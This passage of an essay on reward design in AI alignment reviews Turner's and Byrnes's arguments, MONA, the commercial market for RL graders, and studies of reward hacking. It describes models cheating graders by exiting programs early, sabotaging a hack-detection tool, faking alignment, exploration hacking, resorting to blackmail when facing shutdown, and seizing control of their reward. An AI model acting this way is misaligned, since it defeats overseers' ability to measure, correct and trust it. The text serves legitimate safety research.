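There is a good case for counting oversight researchers too, because they usually produce training signals. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a list of problems that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants researchers to take up, describes scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding desired behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* describes it as a technique in which less capable models provide the training signals for more powerful ones.

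For example, in debate, a well-known proposal for scalable oversight, two AI systems argue about the answer to a hard question, a judge decides which made the better case, and the winner gets the reward. The judge's decision is a reward function in the ordinary sense, since it turns what happened into a number. Debate researchers look for rules under which an honest argument is the best way to win, just as Ng, Harada and Russell looked for bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged. The theory is well ahead of the experiments. UK AISI notes that positive results beyond a minimal two-turn exchange have been hard to demonstrate, even with the most capable models.

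About 60 people work on RL safety and the two small oversight agendas combined. Including chain-of-thought monitoring raises the total to nearly 120, close to the number who work on reverse engineering.

Monitoring is the least convincing addition, because a developer can read a model's reasoning, find a problem, and investigate it without training the model on the monitor's verdict. One reason to keep monitoring separate from training is that, in experiments by Bowen Baker and colleagues that UK AISI cites, some ways of supervising a model's reasoning led to reward hacking that was increasingly hard to spot.

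Oversight researchers also ask a different question about reward from Byrnes. They ask whether the score is correct, while he asks what an agent trained on that score would come to want. Even if the score is perfect, the agent may come to want something other than what it rewards. UK AISI also lists the problem of exploration hacking, in which an agent deliberately avoids its best answers during training so that training will not change it. An agent that never tries the rewarded behaviour cannot learn from the reward for it, so, as the institute points out, exploration hacking could cause harm even if every policy that earned the maximum reward were safe.

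Some work closer to Byrnes's question is classified as interpretability. A lie detector that monitors a model's internal activity could supply the evidence that a non-behaviorist reward needs. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, is about using lie detectors in training. Byrnes expects the evasion mentioned in the title when a reward depends on catching dishonest thoughts. Arb Research lists the paper under both post-training and lie detection, but not under RL safety. An estimated 10 to 50 people work on lie detectors, and at least a few of them are doing reward design.

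Oversight research uses the methods of reward design, but most oversight researchers are not trying to design an agent's motives. Someone calling for a field devoted to designing motives can fairly leave most of them out of the count, though their work is still relevant to that field.

### The researchers

Byrnes, at Astera, is the only person Arb Research names for brain-like AGI safety. Knox and several co-workers at the University of Texas at Austin study how people write reward functions and how to help them do it better. Booth's research on experts' mistakes belongs to the same line of work. Skalse, who did much of his work at Oxford, studies the mathematics of when a learned reward is good enough to optimise. Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced assistance games and inverse reward design with colleagues at Berkeley, including Anca Dragan. He now leads a group at the Massachusetts Institute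 of Technology, and Dragan works on safety at Google DeepMind.

Google DeepMind has produced one of the clearest recent examples of reward design for safety. It is called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and Sebastian Farquhar, David Lindner, Rohin Shah and colleagues published it in 2025. In ordinary RL, an agent gets credit at each step for the rewards that follow, so it can learn to do something pointless or harmful now because it leads to a high score later. With MONA, the training signal for each step is

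immediate reward + the overseer's approval of that step

and nothing that happens afterwards counts. This is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0 and adding a forecast. The overseer, who may be a person or another model, looks ahead and judges whether the step seems useful. The agent has no reason to set up a trick whose benefit comes later, unless the overseer approves of the set-up.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, making the tests easy did not increase its reward for writing them, because the reward for passing came at a later step.

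This safety limits the agent, which cannot learn a brilliant plan if the overseer fails to see the point of its early steps. Silver and Sutton make a similar complaint about human judgement. MONA also removes only hacks that take several steps. An agent could still learn to win approval for a single step by making it look better than it is, and the method is not meant to make the agent care about anyone. Even so, it shows that researchers at a leading company are changing the reward signal itself to prevent reward hacking. Arb Research lists MONA under "mild optimisation" and among methods that use AI to help align AI, but not under RL safety, so the 45 people may not include those who worked on it.

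### The market for environments and graders

Far more money goes into rewards for commercial purposes. To train a language model as an agent, a company needs environments for it to act in, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a shopping site. It also needs tasks, each with an instruction and a grader. The grader may run a set of tests or use another model to score the work against a list of criteria. Each grader is a reward function for one task, and companies now buy them by the thousand.

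Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, asked 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers about this market. Several said a task costs roughly $200 to $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack may cost $300,000. Suppliers' contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That would still be small next to spending on computing, which was projected to reach about $19 billion in 2026 for OpenAI's research and development alone.

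Later figures suggest that the market has kept growing. A product head at the data company Scale AI said that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a supplier of simulated financial work whose customers include four of the five leading closed-model AI companies in the United States. Its chief executive put the nine-person company's annual revenue in the mid-eight figures. Another supplier, Deeptune, raised $43 million in March 2026 and agreed four months later to sell itself to the data company Mercor. Investors also put $40 million into Bespoke Labs (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*) and valued the supplier Fleet at $750 million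 (Palazzolo, *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*).

This industry has a strong interest in at least one alignment problem, reward hacking. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may search for the published solution or find the fix in the project's later history. Suppliers usually need many rounds of checking before a high score from a grader shows that the model really did the task. Buyers have a financial reason to insist on sound graders, because one supplier estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, which a faulty grader can waste.

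Nobody seems to have counted the people who build graders, but there are probably more of them than in any of the alignment agendas in the table. If their work counts as reward design, then reward design is one of the busiest activities in AI. But they are trying to make graders measure a task accurately, and they improve a grader after catching a hack in what the model did, so any hacks they miss continue to earn reward.

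UK AISI notes that developers correct reward hacking by fixing the environments where they find it, which probably leaves the hacks that are harder to catch. It has asked for a theoretical model of what happens next, including whether the trained model will develop increasingly complex hacks. This is close to Byrnes's argument about undetected lies. UK AISI says it knows of no earlier work on this question, although Byrnes and others have argued about it informally.

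### The funders

Both UK AISI lists belong to the Alignment Project, an international fund the institute set up in July 2025 with governments, companies and charities. The fund is the clearest case of a large funder explicitly asking for work on rewards. Both lists include the topic "Reward model training and red-teaming" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults). The suggested projects include measuring when a reward model disagrees with a separate evaluation, building deliberately faulty reward models to see whether researchers can detect the faults, and studying what a reward model learns when its human judges see only part of the output.

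According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and chose 60. Total funding was £27 million, an average of about £450,000 a project, and included £5.6 million from OpenAI.

The institute described three of the winners to show the range. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system that assesses how reliable information is and has as little agency as possible. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are testing a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict. The economists' work is closest to reward design, since they study how rules and incentives shape behaviour,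 but none of the three projects aims to find a reward function that would give an agent good motives. The call does not include that goal either. Its reward topics concern scores that a model cannot game, mostly for language models.

Other money is harder to trace by topic. Arb Research lists Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford, Carnegie Mellon University and Coefficient Giving as backers of RL safety. It lists Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute and several smaller funds for assistance games, and only Astera for brain-like AGI safety. Transformer's analysis in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* found that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), then the largest charitable funder in the area, had paid for about $12 million of technical work on alignment and oversight in the previous year. Halluminate's $30 million round alone was two and a half times that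 amount.

The timing is poor for researchers who want to start on the subject. The Alignment Project had planned to take new applications in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants.

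## Does the reward function decide what a trained agent will want?

A field of reward design could produce agents with good motives only if reward functions strongly influence motives. Byrnes's second premise is that they do. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in RL theory, made the best-known objection. Since late 2025, several teams have tested the connection between reward functions and motives in language models.

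### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that a very capable RL agent usually won't want reward. Many people infer that it will, because RL textbooks describe an agent as maximising its reward. Reward is a signal that changes the agent during training, making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The agent need not think about the signal, let alone care about it.

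Turner's first example is eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led you there, such as noticing that the shop was nearby or looking forward to the company. If you weren't thinking about reward, no thought about reward gets strengthened. Someone who goes to the shop thinking about how good the pizza will feel could gradually come to care mostly about the feeling, but motives can also develop in other ways.

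He then imagines a person who presses a button whenever an AI system puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the system did to get the rubbish there. If the system later worked out what the button does and pressed it itself, it would turn into a system that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor. If it cares about tidying, it therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward, so this system would not count as one.

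Turner argues that training selects for whatever goes along with reward just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. Training on CoinRun, for example, selected for running to the right. Some theorems guarantee that certain RL algorithms find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive. Under those assumptions, a person would inevitably travel across the world to get a sufficiently rewarding drug.

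Turner has since narrowed the argument. He originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but withdrew this wording in November 2022 because it isn't true in general. In 2023 he added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without having it plan with a model of the world. He also admits that people are a difficult case for his argument, because he thinks most would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

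He advises researchers to stop looking for an objective that would be safe to maximise and instead ask which rewards, given at which moments, would build good habits of thought in an agent. Researchers who took this advice would still study reward functions, but they would have to judge a reward by its effects inside the agent, which would require interpretability.

### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes accepts that RL does not produce perfect maximisers. In July 2026 he answered objections of this kind by arguing that an agent can make mistakes, have inconsistent preferences, or want something other than its exact reward and still be dangerous, because the danger comes from a lack of concern for people. An agent that wanted a varied mixture of office supplies, for example, would be no safer than one that wanted only paperclips. If training produced an agent with no long-term goals, he expects developers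 would keep working until they got one that had them, because hard projects need somebody who wants them done.

Byrnes also considers the hopeful possibility that an agent is kind by chance early on, earns reward for it, and becomes kinder. Suppose the reward comes when a supervisor smiles. He thinks the agent would learn to want the smile instead of to be kind, because a smile is an easier concept to learn, comes closer in time to the reward, and predicts it better.

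His other reply is that Turner and like-minded researchers mostly discuss agents that don't plan. Such an agent acts on habits formed in training, so if it has never pressed the button, it has no habit of pressing it. A planning agent can choose a plan it has never tried, and training keeps correcting its value function towards the reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern has also disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. Turner had looked at a few planning designs and thought his main lessons applied to them, though he expected the design to affect which values develop.

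The difference is smaller than it first appears. A planning agent will press the button only if its value function predicts that pressing it is good, and an agent that has never pressed it has to guess. Byrnes himself says that a part of the reward function that has never produced a reward doesn't influence what the agent currently wants. A clever enough agent could delete that part before it took effect.

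Byrnes's reply defends his pessimism about ordinary reward functions well. It gives less support to the idea that a better reward function would solve the problem, since he concedes that even an excellent one could lead to goal misgeneralization.

### Motives that fit the reward too loosely or too closely

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes assumes an agent with two learning processes, one for beliefs and one for desires. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gives a person a new belief without changing their desires, while trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire. In an RL agent, the process that updates desires keeps moving them closer to what the reward function rewards, including anything it rewards by mistake.

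He calls it over-sculpting when an agent's desires come to fit the reward so closely that the agent exploits the reward function's errors. The boat that circled its lagoon in CoastRunners is an example. Under-sculpting happens when the updates stop too soon, or never cover some situation, so the agent keeps a desire that the reward function would have corrected, as with the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

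An agent can also limit how training updates its desires. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, so smoking has never changed his desires. Turner's tidy AI system likewise avoids an update by leaving the button alone. Byrnes expects capable agents to protect their desires by default. For example, a man halfway through a disarmament campaign would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is, because the campaign would then fail. This tendency helps a designer if the agent's desires are already good, but is a problem if they aren't.

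More training brings more reward hacking, other things equal, but Byrnes doubts that engineers could solve the problem by no longer updating an agent's desires after a while. Early stopping helps against overfitting because a model first learns the real pattern in its data and then starts to learn the noise. It would help against reward hacking if the agent learned what its designer meant before it learned the loopholes. Returning to dishonesty, Byrnes argues that "don't get caught" is no more complicated a rule than honesty, because both require the agent to keep track of what somebody else believes. He expects an agent to learn "don't get caught" first, since it relates directly to something visible, the other person's annoyance. If he is right, the motive is wrong from the first update, so stopping earlier would not fix it.

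A designer could instead find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the agent, mark it as strongly desirable, and prevent later training from weakening it. Byrnes proposed a version of this in 2023 and has since become more pessimistic about it. A concept is a loose bundle of associations, which can conflict in new situations. For example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith might fit some associations of "helpful" but not others. A person unsure about such a case consults their own moral reactions, which come partly from innate rewards. An agent without similar reactions would have to extend the concept in some other way, and Byrnes expects it to make blatant mistakes.

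One reader disagreed, pointing out that Claude already reasons sensibly about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions it got from human writing and later training. The reader also doubted that innate reactions explain so much of human morality, since for most of history people lived beside slaves, saw them suffer, and did not object. Much of morality may therefore come from culture, which a system can learn from text. The objection is serious because it suggests a source of good motives that doesn't depend on a reward function, though only for an agent that learns from culture and comes to care about what it learns.

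Byrnes suspects that the answer is to freeze some updates and not others, and that human compassion works this way, through non-behaviorist rewards. He offers no design for doing this. By his account, two agents with the same reward function can want different things if their desires stopped changing at different points, so a designer would have to choose when the reward takes effect as well as what it is.

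### The same reward with different instructions

These arguments were mostly theoretical until November 2025, when Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They took a pretrained language model and gave it extra documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it with RL on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones they knew it could cheat. One trick was a command that ends a program early and reports success, so the grader counts the tests as passed.

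The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, and around the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12 percent of trials. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to share its developers' aims about half the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

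The researchers then repeated the training with the same reward function. The only change was a line added to the instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but the broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent.

The likely explanation is pretraining. In human writing, people who cheat when told not to tend to be dishonest in other ways, so rewarding such cheating also strengthens the model's tendency to act like that kind of person. If the instructions allow the cheating, an honest and cooperative person could do the same thing. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that training specifies motives less tightly than actions, so developers may be able to preserve good motives even in environments that reward bad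 behaviour.

This result complicates Byrnes's premise. The reward function and the rewarded behaviour hardly differed between the two runs, yet the resulting models differed a great deal, so a researcher could not have predicted from the reward function alone which run would produce the saboteur. But the trouble began with a reward function that rewarded cheating, and the team also found that preventing the cheating prevented the wider harm. A sound grader would have been another remedy.

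Later work complicates the picture. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute followed up the study outside Anthropic's production training and, as their title indicates, found some of the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment, so a model may look cured until a prompt contains the right trigger. Part of the improvement from inoculation prompting could be misalignment hidden in this way.

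Anthropic's follow-up, by Richard Qi and colleagues in August 2026, found a narrower pattern. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot and would not try to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do these things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. The first Anthropic model had apparently learned to be a bad character in general, while this one had learned to do what a grader seemed likely to reward.

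### Good answers learned for bad reasons

A second line of work manipulates the instructions even more directly. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, including Turner, have a model answer a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train it as though it had given the same answer to a prompt that permits misbehaviour. Suppose a programming task has a faulty test, and the flawed reward favours code written specially to pass it. The first prompt makes such code rarer, and training with the second teaches the model to avoid it even when it has permission. The reward is still flawed, but training on it does less damage.

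Without any correction to the reward, the method reduced four kinds of misbehaviour in models: writing for an evaluation metric at the expense of the answer's quality, special-casing code to pass incorrect tests, lying to users, and flattering them.

An earlier experiment by Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), found the reverse effect. They prompted a model to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on only the honest solutions, with the prompt removed. The model cheated more often after this training than before. The written reasoning that came with the honest solutions discussed cheating more than usual, and training strengthened that reasoning along with the answers.

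This was imitation of selected answers, not full RL, but it comes close to directly testing Turner's claim. Judging outcomes perfectly was not enough, because training also strengthened the thoughts that led to them. Reward designers who study only what a reward function counts as success would miss this, as would suppliers who make graders more accurate.

Documents can have a similar influence before any reward arrives. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They trained two identical models on the same statements of cheese preferences. One model had first been trained on documents that attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. The first then took pro-American positions on policy, and the second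 favoured accessible products in art and fashion. In a test where a model learns that it faces shutdown and may resort to blackmail or espionage, training on documents about its intended values cut misbehaviour from 54 to 7 percent in one model and from 68 to 5 percent in another. The researchers have not yet tested whether the effect survives heavy RL.

All of these techniques require a model that already has concepts of honesty, permission and cheating when training begins, which a system like AlphaZero lacks. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against studying rewards alone in language models than in the agents Byrnes has in mind.

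### Siding with the grader

Although instructions and documents have so much influence, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's motives also tended to change with more RL. The study, by OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as a model basing its behaviour on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether it wants the reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

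To measure this, the researchers changed a model's beliefs and watched whether its behaviour followed. They trained one copy on invented papers, news articles and textbooks implying that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the Python language, while another authority prefers ordinary for-loops. A second copy read documents implying the opposite. The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership, or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. The grader gap is then

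share of comprehensions when the grader likes them − share when the grader dislikes them

If the first copy wrote comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 40 points. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. The two authorities must conflict because a model that learned only that graders like comprehensions might use them for an innocent reason, such as inferring that the user likes them too.

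The team applied the method to successive stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to rise over the run. In documents where two other authorities conflicted, the gap stayed small and fairly flat, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then could finish its task only by using it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The early model behaved much the same whatever it believed about the grader, but the late model's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

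Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models whose dispositions they already knew. Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, and its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A second model, Kimi K2.5, had developed a weaker tendency to hack, and its gap changed far less. The team also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the measure correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

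In one example, the behavior comes close to that of the reward optimizer Turner thought unlikely. A late-stage model received a request for a random odd number, along with a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even ones, and it answered 4. Turner has since argued that most reward hacking by language models is a different phenomenon, because a model that hard-codes the answers to a test has found an unintended solution and need not care about reward itself. The distinction is fair, and the OpenAI study makes it too, but it isn't enough to dismiss the result, because the study measures sensitivity to the grader, not how often models hack.

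Turner's original argument even helps to explain it. He said that an agent would most easily become a reward optimizer if it already made decisions with reward in mind, and that he had not analysed RL that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has been trained on a lot of text about graders, tests and RL. Unlike the AI system in his rubbish example, it can think about reward from the start, and training can strengthen that thinking.

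The finding gives only limited support to work on reward design. What graders reward apparently matters more as RL continues, so a faulty grader does more harm. But the researchers produced these differences after RL had ended, by changing what the model believed about its grader. Even with a perfect reward function, a reward-seeking model's behavior could still change whenever its beliefs about its grader changed.

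### What training selects for

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a mathematical account of why some traits spread during RL, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Related papers borrow an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In simple cases it amounts to

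change in how common a trait is ∝ covariance of the trait with reward

where the covariance is positive if attempts that show the trait tend to score above average. The trait doesn't have to cause the high scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy policy whose reward depends only on the quality of its actions. With the reward function held fixed, an irrelevant trait became more common when it happened to go with quality and less common when it went against it. A trait that no attempt displayed could not change at all.

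Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10 percent of attempts, these attempts pass twice as often as the others, and each round of training reproduces attempts in proportion to their success. The odds of the trait then double every round, rising from 1:9 to 32:9 after five rounds, or 78 percent of attempts. If the trait had begun in only one attempt in a thousand, it would have reached just 3 percent after five rounds, but about half after ten. The starting frequency therefore matters a great deal in a short run, but a steady advantage in reward can outweigh it over a long one.

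Varied training may add to this advantage. If 10,000 practice attempts are split evenly across 10 environments, a trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, that number falls to 10. A habit of working out what the grader rewards may be useful in all 10,000 attempts either way. Van der Weij and colleagues therefore predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Turner had already written in 2022 that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward on every task, but each specialised habit on only a few.

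*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a toy model, where reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still take over if training is varied enough. The threshold is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of variety against starting probability, so each tenfold drop in starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

However, reading the instructions carefully and doing what the user meant is also a habit that transfers, because it is useful in nearly every environment. It gets less reward than reward-seeking only where the grader rewards something other than what the user meant, and the quality of the reward function determines how much less. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four kinds of environment without being told to. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that motives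 other than a desire for reward would fit training about as well, so removing the loopholes would not by itself show which motive the model had learned.

Some evidence suggests that these calculations work outside toy models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicted how a language model's behaviours would change during RL from how common each behaviour was beforehand and how much advantage it had under the reward function. With one constant fitted on a single run, its equation predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. It also predicted how far changes to the reward function would suppress misbehaviour. Reward designers would want this kind of forecast, and making it requires information about the model as well as the reward.

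Designers can also use rewards to make good traits more common. OpenAI researchers added a small share of tasks that rewarded truthfulness, fairness and concern for people to ordinary RL. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and training on health questions alone made it less deceptive in other areas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training*. Those benchmarks measure behaviour, so a model that had learned to please graders might also do well on them.

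The same equation explains how inoculation prompting can work even though rewards are powerful. The reward function selects between motives only when they lead to different scores, and its influence then grows as training continues. If an honest model with permission to cheat and a dishonest one both get full marks, their motives don't covary with reward, so training favours neither. The instructions and the model's earlier training then determine which motive it has. A designer who wanted to rely on the reward function to produce a caring agent would need it to score that agent higher than one that only pretended to care.

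## Can any reward function be safe for a very capable agent?

Some critics doubt that any reward function could still distinguish an agent that cares from one that pretends to once the agent is very capable. If they are right, researchers in the field Byrnes wants would find little. The critics rely on a theorem about imperfect rewards and an argument about agents that work out where their reward comes from. Byrnes responds mostly by pointing to people, who are often kind when nobody is watching and whose brains, in his view, contain a reward function.

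### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A designer rarely has the true reward, a function that ranks every policy as the people concerned would, and has to use a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy is safe. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

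where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under the two functions. Switching from π to π′ is then an improvement by one measure and a loss by the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. In this environment, a designer can safely leave rooms out of the reward if their total value is no greater than the value of any single room left in.

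But this assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also act at random, and one policy cleans the attic with probability one half and otherwise cleans nothing. That policy earns 0.5 under the second proxy, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 0. But the owner gets half a clean room on average from the random policy and a whole one from cleaning the kitchen, so the pair of reward functions is now hackable.

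Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or the two rank all policies identically. An unhackable proxy is therefore useful only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum,

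J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of these counts, the one in which return rises fastest. When policies can be random, their counts fill a solid region of the space. Unless the two directions agree, some small step inside the region raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy, or that seldom act at random, doesn't help, because those policies fill a solid region too.

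When an agent has a finite list of possible policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies. This guarantee usually doesn't apply to neural networks, because they can usually vary their choices by any small amount and so have infinitely many possible policies.

The theorem is still weaker than it sounds, because a proxy can count as hackable even when the resulting loss is negligible. Suppose the proxy values the attic at 1.001 and the other rooms at 1. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.9995 then scores slightly more than certainly cleaning the kitchen, but the owner loses an average of 0.0005 of a room. If a proxy is wrong by at most δ on every step, the policy that maximises it falls short of the best true return by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1, γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01,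 the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and note that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking.

A pessimist can reply that real proxies, such as learned reward models, tend to fail badly in unfamiliar situations rather than being slightly wrong everywhere. The theorem also implies that, contrary to a common hope, a designer cannot write a reward for one narrow task and be sure that pursuing it would never conflict with people's broader values. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and checking the result before deploying it. Byrnes expects that check to fail for the agents he has in mind.

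However, the theorem compares two rankings of policies, and Byrnes only needs a reward function that produces an agent that cares about people, even if the function doesn't rank every policy as people would. The innate human rewards for sugar, status and company would be a terrible measure of human welfare, yet people who learned from them sometimes care about strangers.

Even with a perfect reward function, a planning agent can choose badly if the world model it uses to predict the results of its plans is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. The paper proves that, over large sets of policies, exploitability is essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. The problem disappears when the discount factor γ is 0, because the agent then has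 no future rewards to mispredict. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which the problem stays limited. This is an argument for short-sighted training methods such as MONA, whatever reward the designer chooses.

### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably try to seize control of its reward. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward. From what the agent has seen so far, its reward may be the number on the box or the number in front of the camera. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 written on it in front of the camera.

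Suppose the display usually shows 0.8 and γ is 0.99. Carrying on as before is then worth 0.8/(1 − 0.99) = 80, while a permanent 1 would be worth 100. If the agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its reward depends on what the camera sees, the test has an expected gain of about 2 and sacrifices at most one step's reward of 0.8. The test is worthwhile at any probability above about 4 percent. Once the agent knows that the camera determines its reward, the best plan is to keep the paper in place for as long as possible. People who might remove it become a threat, and the agent can always use more energy and equipment to guard against them.

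Cohen and his co-authors set out six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and it understands what it could gain from learning more.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
4. An experiment to tell the explanations apart costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
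6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first two come close to defining a very capable agent, and the last two are plausible for an agent that acts freely in the world. Turner would object to the more basic assumption that the agent plans for future reward at all. If rewards merely taught the agent to want a good world, it has no reason to use the paper.

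The third assumption is the one a reward designer could hope to make false. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them believe their ill child was well, even though their pleasant feelings about the child's health have always come from believing the child was well. They care more about the child than about the belief, and a system that learned from human writing might have a similar bias. Cohen and his co-authors argue that designers should not expect such a bias to appear by itself, although they do not prove that it is impossible. Byrnes agrees that designers should not expect it.

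One reader of Byrnes's essay objected more broadly that no single number looks stable once an agent optimises it hard. Combining many measurements doesn't help, since their weighted sum is also a single number. But this is a generalisation from the numbers people have tried. Byrnes shares the reader's low opinion of those, but disagrees with the reader because he thinks one reward function is already known to work, at least for most people.

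### Compassion for absent people

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being offering him a bubble tea for his spouse if he sacrifices a planet of happy, peaceful aliens. He could never meet the aliens, and nobody would ever find out. He says he would refuse because thinking about the aliens would trigger negative reward in his brain. He thinks an AI system that had learned from a behaviorist reward would come to accept this kind of offer, because breaking rules undetected had always been rewarded.

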